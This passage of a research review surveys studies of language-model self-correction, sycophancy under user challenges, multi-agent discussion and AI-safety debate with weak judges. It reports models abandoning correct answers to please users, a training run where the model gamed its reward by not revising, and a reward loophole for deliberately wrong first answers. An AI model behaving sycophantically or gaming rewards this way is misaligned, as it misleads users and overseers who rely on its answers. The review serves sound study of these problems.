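The largest drops are hard to interpret because the researchers took the original scores for six of the methods from another paper. They measured both scores themselves for the other two and still found large drops, from 80.1% to 65.7% and from 85.8% to 59.9%. Hou and colleagues also mention that the instruction could make answers noncommittal, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect evasive answers instead of false ones.

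Their alternative, MetaCrit, separates answering from criticism by using four calls to a model. The first call answers the question, and the second assesses that answer but may not rewrite it. The third criticises the reasoning in light of the assessment, and the fourth combines everything into a final answer. With GPT-3.5, MetaCrit scored 94.1% on TruthfulQA. It scored 75.3% without the second call and 76.6% without the third.

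These results suggest that separating the roles helps, but they don't show how often MetaCrit changes right answers to wrong ones, because Hou and colleagues report overall accuracy but not these changes. They recommend omitting the third call when the answer is already clear, because they say it reversed correct judgements in a test of social stereotypes. But their own table shows the opposite, with accuracy falling from 82.1% to 79.1% when they left the call out.

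### SCoRe: training a model to revise

Training can reduce right-to-wrong flips more directly. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind. The researchers started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of 500 competition math problems on its first attempt. They then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct the error, "if any". Its accuracy fell to 41.4%, because it made 79 right answers wrong and fixed only 23 wrong ones.

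The simplest remedy, training the model to imitate good corrections, did not work well. When Kumar and colleagues trained it only on successful corrections, it changed more right answers to wrong ones (19.6% of all problems, up from 15.8%), because every example had rewarded a change. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right cut this to 2.2%, but the model then corrected wrong answers on only 2.6% of problems. With another imitation method, adding such examples stopped the model from turning any right answer wrong or any wrong answer right.

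Another problem is that the examples contain the original model's mistakes. As training changes the model, its mistakes change too, and it becomes worse at correcting them.

Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch because the model trains on its own current answers. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second answers, the model learned to write its best answer first and then not change it. On the training problems, this earned as much reward as learning to correct mistakes.

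SCoRe trains the model in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises first answers that drift from the original model's. Improving the first answer brings no extra reward, so the model has to learn to make useful changes when it revises.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

α × (second answer's score − first answer's score),

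where a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The table shows the total for both answers with α = 2, a value chosen for illustration, leaving aside a penalty for drifting from the original model.

| First answer → second answer | Total without the bonus | Total with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 3 |
| Right → right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
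| Right → wrong | 1 | −1 |

By the time the model revises, the first answer's score is fixed. The bonus then triples both the gain from fixing an answer and the loss from spoiling one, so a change is still worthwhile only if it is more likely to fix the answer than to spoil it. The bonus does change the importance of the second answer relative to the first, which matters in SCoRe because the same model writes both. In Critique-RL, subtracting the original answer's score made no difference because the critic had not written that answer.

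Under the rewards in the table, a model could also earn more by giving a deliberately wrong first answer and then a right one than by giving two right answers. There is no sign that the model exploited this loophole, since its first answers were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

The results below cover math and programming. For programming, the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of tasks and tested it on HumanEval. The last two columns show shares of all problems.

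| Model | First answer right | Second answer right | Right → wrong | Wrong → right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, math | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| With SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, programming | 53.7% | 56.7% | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| With SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 3.0% | 15.2% |

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction in math by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. But in programming, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers.

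In math, SCoRe raised the share of wrong answers that the model fixed from about 10% to 14.5%, so greater reluctance to change answers can't explain the whole result. The share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones fell from 30% to about 2%. At the original rates, a review would raise accuracy only for a model that started below about 24%, and SCoRe's rates move that threshold to about 86%.

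Both the bonus and the first stage of SCoRe seem to matter, though the differences are small. With the full method, second answers were correct on 22 more problems out of 500 than first answers, compared with 13 more without the bonus and 11 more without the first stage. SCoRe needs an answer key during training but not afterwards, and the researchers trained it for only one round of revision.

### Whether models still cannot correct themselves

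Recent models can improve their answers by reviewing them when the task gives them something definite to check, so the general claim that models "cannot self-correct" no longer holds. When checking an answer takes about as much knowledge as producing it, review still helps little and can make the answer worse.

The clearest evidence comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models without tools or outside feedback. One task, SAT, is to find a combination of true and false values that satisfies a list of logical conditions. A solution can be hard to find, but checking one only requires going through the list. The other tests in the table are BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which require expert knowledge. The last two columns are calculated from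 the published results.

| Test | Model | Accuracy before → after | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 74% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 0% | 100% |
| BBEH, open answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% → 31.9% | 24% | 14% |
| BBEH, open answers | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.9% → 82.3% | 0.5% | 9% |
| HLE | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% | 12% |
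| HLE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% | 16% |

On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned more than three quarters of its right answers. Its accuracy still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to lose, but the rise was not statistically significant. Its second answers were not much better than fresh guesses. Any model that corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates would lose accuracy if it started above about 37%.

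The comparison between tests is not entirely fair, because on BBEH and HLE the models had to write a critique before revising, while on SAT they revised directly. Writing the critique may have led them to abandon some right answers. But within BBEH, where the procedure was the same throughout, tasks whose answers were easier to verify, as rated by two other AI models, also tended to show larger gains.

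In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several words on the board, and there is no single right clue. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high rate of revision as a warning that something is wrong with the prompt or the task.

Reasoning models already do much of their checking before they answer, which leaves less for a separate review to find. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports only marginal gains from adding self-correction methods to DeepSeek-V3, which it counts as a reasoning model. Even models without reasoning training can do some of this checking. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that they could recover, within a single response, from errors that researchers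 had planted in their reasoning.

Models improve even less on open-ended work. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, and an answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist of about ten. The models could revise their answers up to four times. The share of answers that passed changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, ended at 31.3%, though it gained 5 points in law.

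DeepSeek-R1 used about 70% fewer tokens to reason after its first attempt. In its second revision, 19.1% of the graded results went from right to wrong and 8.1% went from wrong to right. The graded results are probably checklist items, since only about 8% of its complete answers passed.

Outside feedback made a much larger difference. When Lee and colleagues told the models which checklist items they had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 79.0%. Small models improved less, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1%. When the researchers disclosed only half of the checklist, the models generally fixed those items but struggled with the rest.

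Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved greatly, to 75.8%, when it received the whole checklist without being told which items it had failed. It could evidently fix many problems once it was told what to look for. But part of the gain comes from having the grader's criteria, much as the writing task in the 2023 study became easier once the first prompt stated all the requirements.

Running code is a more practical source of feedback because it doesn't require an answer key. On the materials science questions, four of the five models did better when they wrote Python code and used its results, and the fifth did about the same. Zhang and colleagues found that using code reduced calculation errors in every model, while self-review did not consistently reduce any type of error. However, code can't supply missing knowledge of materials science, and a program that applies the wrong formula will still run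 without showing that the formula is wrong.

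## Models that abandon correct answers when challenged

Objections to a model's work sometimes come from the model itself, and often from a user, another model or an automated reviewer. A spurious outside objection does little harm if the model keeps its correct answer, but many models abandon the answer. Researchers use "sycophancy" for the tendency to side with a user at the expense of accuracy.

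### "Are you sure?"

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, measured this with a simple test called FlipFlop:

1. The model answers a classification question.
2. A simulated user challenges the answer without giving any argument.
3. The model confirms or changes its answer. If its reply is unclear, the user asks for a final answer.

The researchers ran 67,640 of these conversations with ten models, five challenges and seven tasks, which included science questions, legal questions and spotting logical fallacies. They left out tasks on which a model's first answers were hardly better than chance. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy. All ten models are now obsolete, so the results matter mainly as history. The table shows six of the models.

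| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude V1.3 | 59.9% | 71.4% | −35.1 |
| Claude V2 | 53.4% | 69.7% | −24.8 |
| Gemini-Pro | 40.9% | 52.1% | −21.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.9% | 79.7% | −19.7 |
| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | −6.4 |
| PaLM-bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | −5.5 |

Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes were not random. Accuracy still fell because most of the first answers were right. GPT-4, for example, started at 88.4% accuracy. It abandoned 10.4% of its right answers, which lowered its accuracy by about 9.2 points, and changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, which could raise it by at most 3.5 points.

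The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" It fell by 22.8 points when the user claimed that a teacher had called the answer wrong, and by 17.9 when the user claimed to have a doctorate in linguistics.

In one task, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source. Eight of the ten models changed their verdict from "consistent" to "inconsistent" more often than the reverse. Laban and colleagues suggest that these models were being cautious. If so, questioning a judge's approval can be enough to produce a false alarm. By contrast, about 95% of GPT-4's changes were towards "consistent".

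The researchers suspected that models learn to give way whenever someone objects because training data contains few challenges, and most of those occur in conversations where the model was wrong. To test a remedy, they trained Mistral-7b on 10,000 artificial conversations. In half of them the model confirmed a correct first answer, and in the other half it corrected a wrong one.

Training on conversations based on a single task made the problem worse. The best training mixture used three tasks, 40 different challenges and some ordinary instruction data, and cut the average loss of accuracy from 9.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which were not in the training data, the loss fell from 26.5 to 12.9 points. The original model apologised in about 61% of conversations. The trained models almost stopped apologising, but they still abandoned correct answers.

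### How much weight should an objection get?

A challenge is some evidence that an answer is wrong, so a model that becomes less confident isn't necessarily making a mistake. To judge whether it overreacts, researchers need to know how strong that evidence is, so Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, told the model how reliable its challenger was.

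Their main subject was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice attributed to another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also varied whether Gemma could see its first answer or only "xx" in its place. They calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after adjusting them to match how often it was right.

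Suppose the model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses A. If B is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If A is right, the adviser chooses it 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in B should now be

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

An ideal observer would lose 17 points of confidence and keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it and the adviser disagreed, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal. At that ratio, confidence in this example would fall 43 points, to about 37%, and the model would switch to A. If the adviser had instead agreed by choosing B, an ideal observer's confidence would have risen to 90%. Gemma's confidence moved 1.095 times as far as the ideal after agreement, which would take it to 91%.

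The ratio is unstable when the ideal change is close to zero, so the points at which Gemma switched are easier to interpret. An ideal observer follows the adviser whenever its own confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma followed the adviser even when its confidence was much higher than that accuracy.

| Adviser's accuracy | An ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
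|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma changed most answers it had held with less than 77% confidence when an adviser disagreed, even though the adviser was right half the time on two-option questions, which is no better than chance.

These results are for hidden answers, but in an ordinary conversation the model can see what it said. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence by about 21 points, although the answer contained no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model.

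After the researchers subtracted this boost, Gemma still gave opposing advice twice the ideal weight. But the boost and the overweighting roughly cancelled out. When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, it ended up slightly more confident in that answer than the ideal observer. Overweighting criticism therefore does not always make a model give in too often.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain the results, because a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement. GPT-4o behaved similarly to Gemma. Because the models overweight disagreement but not agreement, a critic's mistaken objection will tend to move a model further than mistaken approval from an equally reliable source.

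### The same argument as a reply and side by side

The advice in that experiment was an answer without reasons. Real objections usually include reasons, and a model used as a judge has to weigh them. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether the same reasons persuade a model more when they come in a reply from a user.

The researchers took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice tests and found cases where two models disagreed. In one case, Llama 4 Maverick had to name the fallacy in a sarcastic dismissal of someone's argument. It chose "appeal to indignation", while DeepSeek-V3 chose the correct answer, "horse laugh", which means mocking an argument instead of answering it. The researchers then showed Llama DeepSeek's reasoning in two ways. In the conversation, the reasoning came as the user's reply to Llama's answer. In the judging task, Llama saw both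 answers at once and had to pick the more accurate one.

About half of the original answers were correct. The table shows how often each model replaced a correct answer with the challenger's wrong one.

| Model | As a reply | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
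| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.8% | 16.3% |

Seven of the eight models gave up more right answers in the conversation, though the difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini gave up fewer. The models also corrected more of their wrong answers in the conversation (66% on average, against 56%), so the conversation made them more likely to change both right and wrong answers.

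This finding is compatible with Gemma's tendency to keep an answer it can see, because the two experiments changed different things. Kumaran and colleagues kept the conversation the same and hid the answer, while Kim and Khashabi replaced the conversation with a judging task. A model can favor its own answer and still give too much weight to a user's argument against it.

Confident assertions swayed the models more often than arguments did. The models adopted the challenger's answer 84.5% of the time when the user wrote only "The answer should be C", compared with 56.1% when the user gave the full reasoning. But the quality of the reasoning did matter. Another model rated the arguments in a sample of 319 pairs on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenger's argument scored 0.9 points higher than the original when the challenged model had changed its answer, and 2.6 points lower when it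 had not.

Kim and Khashabi advise anyone who wants to correct a model to open a new session and ask it to compare the two answers. The same advice would apply to anyone disputing an AI reviewer's verdict, since the appeal would otherwise reach the reviewer as a user's reply.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to test the effect of arguments without social pressure. They instructed models to argue for wrong answers to 2,052 exam questions. In a new session, they showed one of these arguments to a model that had answered correctly, with a note that the argument supported another choice. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Qwen3.5-35B 17.5%. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning, which might have helped the models spot flaws in the arguments.

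Two small Qwen models abandoned correct answers more often when the opposing argument was ten sentences long than when it was one, but GPT-5.1's rate went from 25.1% to 21.3%, a drop small enough to be chance. Every model abandoned correct answers more often when told it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose from 64.3% to 83.0%. Like Gemma's tendency to keep its own answer, this suggests that models give more weight to text they identify as their own.

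### Agents that change each other's answers

In a group discussion, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and try again. A model that answered correctly may then face several objections at once. The group's final answer is the one most models give, whereas in debates designed for AI oversight a separate judge decides.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 difficult exam questions. On 1,040 of the questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate tests. In one it only reconsidered its answer, in another it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning.

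The test in which the copies received no information from the others is essential, because they changed 37% of their answers just from reconsidering. FlipFlop had no such comparison, so some of the changes it counted may have had little to do with the user's doubts.

The copies kept their answers on reconsidering in 3,277 cases, and 1,466 of those answers were right. When they saw the other copies' answers, without the reasoning behind them, they gave up 295 of the right answers (20%) for another copy's wrong one. They also corrected 349 of the 1,811 wrong answers (19%). That 19% slightly understates the benefit of discussion, because in 891 of the wrong cases no other copy had the right answer. Where at least one did, the correction rate was 38%.

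Reading the others' reasoning changed another 487 answers that had stayed the same in both of the other tests. Of these, 166 went from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right, so reading the arguments did not make these copies more accurate overall.

The group did not benefit from the discussion either. The majority answer was right on 76.2% of all questions at first. It was right on 77.35% both after the copies reconsidered alone and after they read each other's reasoning, though the discussion used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, the discussion made the majority right on 107 questions and wrong on 107 others.

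The number of peers giving each answer mattered more than whether any of them gave the correct one. In a test with answers from four invented peers, model accuracy was 14.0% when one peer was right, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

Discussion between strong and weak models can reduce accuracy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), the accuracy of a group of two Mistral-7B agents and one Llama-3.1-8B agent fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on an exam benchmark after two rounds of discussion. With one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Mistral agents, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 58.8%, but one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents improved from 88.4% to 92.8% on grade-school math. Each run used only 100 questions, so the smaller changes are weak evidence.

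Wynn and colleagues also told the agents to maximise a payoff that they would receive only for a correct answer. The agents gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. But the payoff was only described in the prompt, and no training reward depended on it, so the result doesn't show that a real reward for accuracy would fail.

### The cost of never giving way

A model could avoid all these errors by never changing its answer. Laban and colleagues point out that such a "stubborn" model would lose no accuracy in FlipFlop, but no one could correct it. Hao and colleagues came close to producing one when they tried to make agents resist their peers regardless of whose answers were right. The agents adopted fewer of their peers' answers, both right and wrong, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

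Stubbornness can also be the main problem in a discussion. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents in the minority held on to right answers more readily than they gave up wrong ones. Success depended mostly on agents' willingness to overturn a wrong consensus.

A fair measure must therefore count both right answers abandoned and wrong answers corrected. Kim and Khashabi subtract one rate from the other and call the result the correction rate. The table gives averages for their eight models. The last column shows the starting accuracy above which challenging every answer would do more harm than good, calculated with the formula f/(f + b) from the discussion of self-review.

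| Form of the challenge | Right answers abandoned (b) | Wrong answers corrected (f) | Correction rate (points) | Harmful above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 | 64% |
| Reply with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 | 59% |
| Reply with only an answer | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 | 55% |

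The two measures rank the challenges differently. A reply with only an answer has the lowest correction rate because it changes few answers, right or wrong, but it's also the safest for an accurate model. If a model that was right 90% of the time behaved like this average and had every answer challenged, it would lose about 12 points of accuracy to replies with only an answer, 22 to side-by-side comparison and 59 to "The answer should be C." The correction rate treats right and wrong answers as equally common, which suits the test but not a model that is usually right.

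Even these figures overstate the benefit of challenging a model, because the challenger always had the right answer when the model was wrong. A user who merely expresses doubt doesn't supply one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model with bare doubt as well as appeals to authority, emotion and popular opinion. The models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, the challenges lower the accuracy of any model that starts with more than about a quarter of its answers right.

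*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) measures the share of right answers that agents abandon after seeing their peers' work, which it calls the vulnerability rate. This rate reached 70% for Ministral-3-8B on a set of hard arithmetic problems. In various other conditions, agents corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned right ones, yet their teams still did worse than agents that had corrected themselves alone.

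### Results for models from 2026

Current models still change their answers when challenged, but which ones do depends on how the user objects. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each model judged whether the behaviour in a short story was wrong or acceptable. The researchers then replayed the conversation with and without a challenge and counted how many more verdicts changed when the user objected. One kind of challenge stated the opposite opinion, and another expressed doubt without offering a verdict.

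| Model | Extra changes after a fairly confident opposite opinion (points) | Extra changes after a hesitant expression of doubt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of challenge were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). GPT-5 mini would look steady if tested only with "Are you sure?", and Sonnet 4.6 would look steady if tested only with contrary opinions.

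An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdicts varied between attempts than on stories where all 21 attempts agreed. Kumaran and colleagues had likewise found that Gemma changed its answer mostly when it was less confident. But in the three models most affected by opposing opinions, about half of the total effect came from stories with unanimous verdicts, because there were many more of them.

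Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers when given a contrary opinion, even on the stories where it was unsure. The stories have no agreed right answers, so it is impossible to tell whether this was good judgement or stubbornness. Huang and Zhang therefore also used arithmetic problems. One model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any new calculation. Counting changed answers would not distinguish these two cases. They also found that placing a written derivation in the conversation could keep a model from changing its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

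Even when questions have right answers, the number of exchanges counted as sycophantic depends on which model grades the answers. *FIGS* (2026) repeated an earlier sycophancy test, SycEval, with GPT-5.6 Luna on 400 mathematical and medical questions. After the most forceful rebuttal, SycEval's method flagged 93 exchanges as sycophantic when GPT-4o graded the answers, but only 40 when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers with the same instructions. The judge developed for *FIGS*, which reads the whole exchange instead of grading each answer separately, flagged 57. By its standard, 56 of the 93 exchanges flagged using GPT-4o's grades were false alarms, and those grades missed another 20 sycophantic exchanges.

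## Debate with a critic that is free to agree

In the group discussions that Hao and colleagues studied, models persuaded one another and the majority decided. In what AI safety researchers call debate, models argue before a separate judge, who decides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A judge who could not find an error alone might recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

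In the usual form of debate, each debater has to defend an assigned answer. When one of the answers is right, the debater defending the other must attack it, so the debate includes objections to correct work. A critic that is free to agree does not have to object, though it may still mistakenly report flaws that don't exist.

### Assigned opponents

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. A program marked quotations that matched the text, so the judge could tell which were accurate.

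Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, and model judges 76%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, the figures were 78% and 54%. Without help, they were 60% and 48%. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew as the researchers selected more persuasive arguments. Khan and colleagues warn that the result depends on the verified quotations, without which a debater could make up a story to fit the wrong answer.

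*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat a single advocate on every task when the researchers assigned the advocate's side at random. This is a weak baseline, though, because the advocate must often defend an answer it would not have chosen. In a later test with human judges, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%.

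Tests like the one with the stories can't show how debate trades false alarms against misses, because the judge has to pick one of two answers. Each wrong pick both accepts a wrong answer and rejects a right one.

### A critic that chooses its side

In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had the judge assess a single answer instead, which separates the two kinds of mistake. Their procedure has four steps:

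1. A proposer writes a solution to a problem.
2. A critic reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it, giving reasons. It doesn't write a solution of its own.
3. The proposer and the critic argue for two rounds, writing at the same time in each.
4. A weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct.

Under the prompt for programming problems, the critic would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge found correct or failed to identify a wrong one. If the two losses are equally bad and the judge is reliable, the critic should disagree only when the solution is more likely wrong than right. But, as in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, these stakes existed only in the prompt and did not affect any training reward.

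The baseline was a proposer that argued for its own solution without a critic. This is fairer than using an advocate assigned an answer at random, because the proposer did not have to defend an answer it would not have given.

The debates covered 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and must then produce a new grid exactly. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could see the whole problem and the whole solution, but often could not have solved the problem itself. It solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%.

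### What macro-F1 measures

Elasky and colleagues report their main results as macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for wrong answers and one for right answers. The score for wrong answers is

2 × wrong answers rejected / (2 × wrong answers rejected + misses + false alarms).

The score for right answers uses "right answers accepted" in place of "wrong answers rejected". Each score runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the calculation for one pair of models, using the published error rates scaled to 1,000 answers.

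| Qwen3.5-122B debating, Qwen3.5-35B judging | Proposer alone | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 103 | 176 |
| Misses | 160 | 87 |
| False alarms | 35 | 34 |
| Right answers accepted | 702 | 703 |
| Score for wrong answers | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Score for right answers | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

A judge that accepted all of these answers would be right on about 74% of them, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.42 because its F1 for wrong answers would be zero.

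### Fewer misses without more false alarms

Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models. The next table shows misses and false alarms as shares of all answers, first with the proposer alone and then with a critic.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
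| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

In the three pairs that gained, misses fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and false alarms did not rise. A judge that had only become stricter would have raised more false alarms. For the first pair, the judge's sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.4 to 2.1. Many errors still got through, and Opus 4.5 accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even with a critic.

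The first pair's gain of 14.0 points depends partly on instructions in the judge's prompt to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check. In one case, the proposer and the critic both correctly approved a program, but the judge rejected it on the grounds that one line would overwrite the end of a list, although the line above prevents this. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and the ones on how to decide doubtful cases, the judge did much better with the proposer alone (0.774, up from 0.692) and slightly better with a critic, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. They consider the smaller figure more reliable.

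A critic that may agree can also prevent false alarms by reassuring the judge that an answer is right, which a critic required to object cannot do. When the judge, Opus 4.5, saw only the answers, it rejected about 35% of the right ones. Adding the critic's opening statement reduced this to about 1%, while misses (wrong answers accepted) rose only from 16.0% to 19.2% of all answers. The proposer's defence reduced false alarms nearly as much, but it raised misses to 27.7%.

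### How often the critics invented flaws

Critics accepted wrong answers more often than they objected to right ones. The first three columns of figures are again shares of all answers, and the last is calculated from them.

| Critic | Wrong answers faulted | Wrong answers endorsed | Right answers faulted | Precision of objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 29.2% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 97% |
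| Claude Opus 4.6, ARC-AGI-2 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programming | 19.2% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B, programming | 15.1% | 17.3% | 3.0% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 21.9% | 13.0% | 10.7% | 67% |

The last column counts any objection to a wrong answer as valid, even if it names the wrong error. Its values also depend on how hard the problems were, and between a quarter and two fifths of the answers were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong and Qwen3.5-122B had misjudged right and wrong answers at the same rates, only about 45% of its objections would have been valid.

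On the ARC puzzles, the critics faulted only three right answers. In one case, the critic worked out the correct rule and the correct row of the grid, then misread a 6 in the proposer's row as a 7. It repeated the claim after the proposer quoted the row again.

Invented flaws were more common in programming. Elasky and colleagues suggest this is because a false account of what a program does is easy to make plausible, while a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples. In one case, the critic stepped through a correct program by hand but forgot that a counter goes down at the end of each pass. It concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3, and stood by its mistake when the proposer pointed it out.

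### Why two pairs gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues say a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks whether the critic's objections are true instead of summarising them as testimony.

In the two pairs without a gain, the critic had little or no advantage over a judge that saw only the answer. Its macro-F1 was slightly lower for gpt-oss and 0.7 points higher for the smaller Qwen pair. A better judge also gains less from the critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge in the first pair with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

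For the second condition, Claude Opus reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts and noted whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three pairs that gained, judges had done so in at least 88% of verdicts, both when the proposer argued alone and after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of verdicts when the proposer argued alone but in only 31% after a full debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

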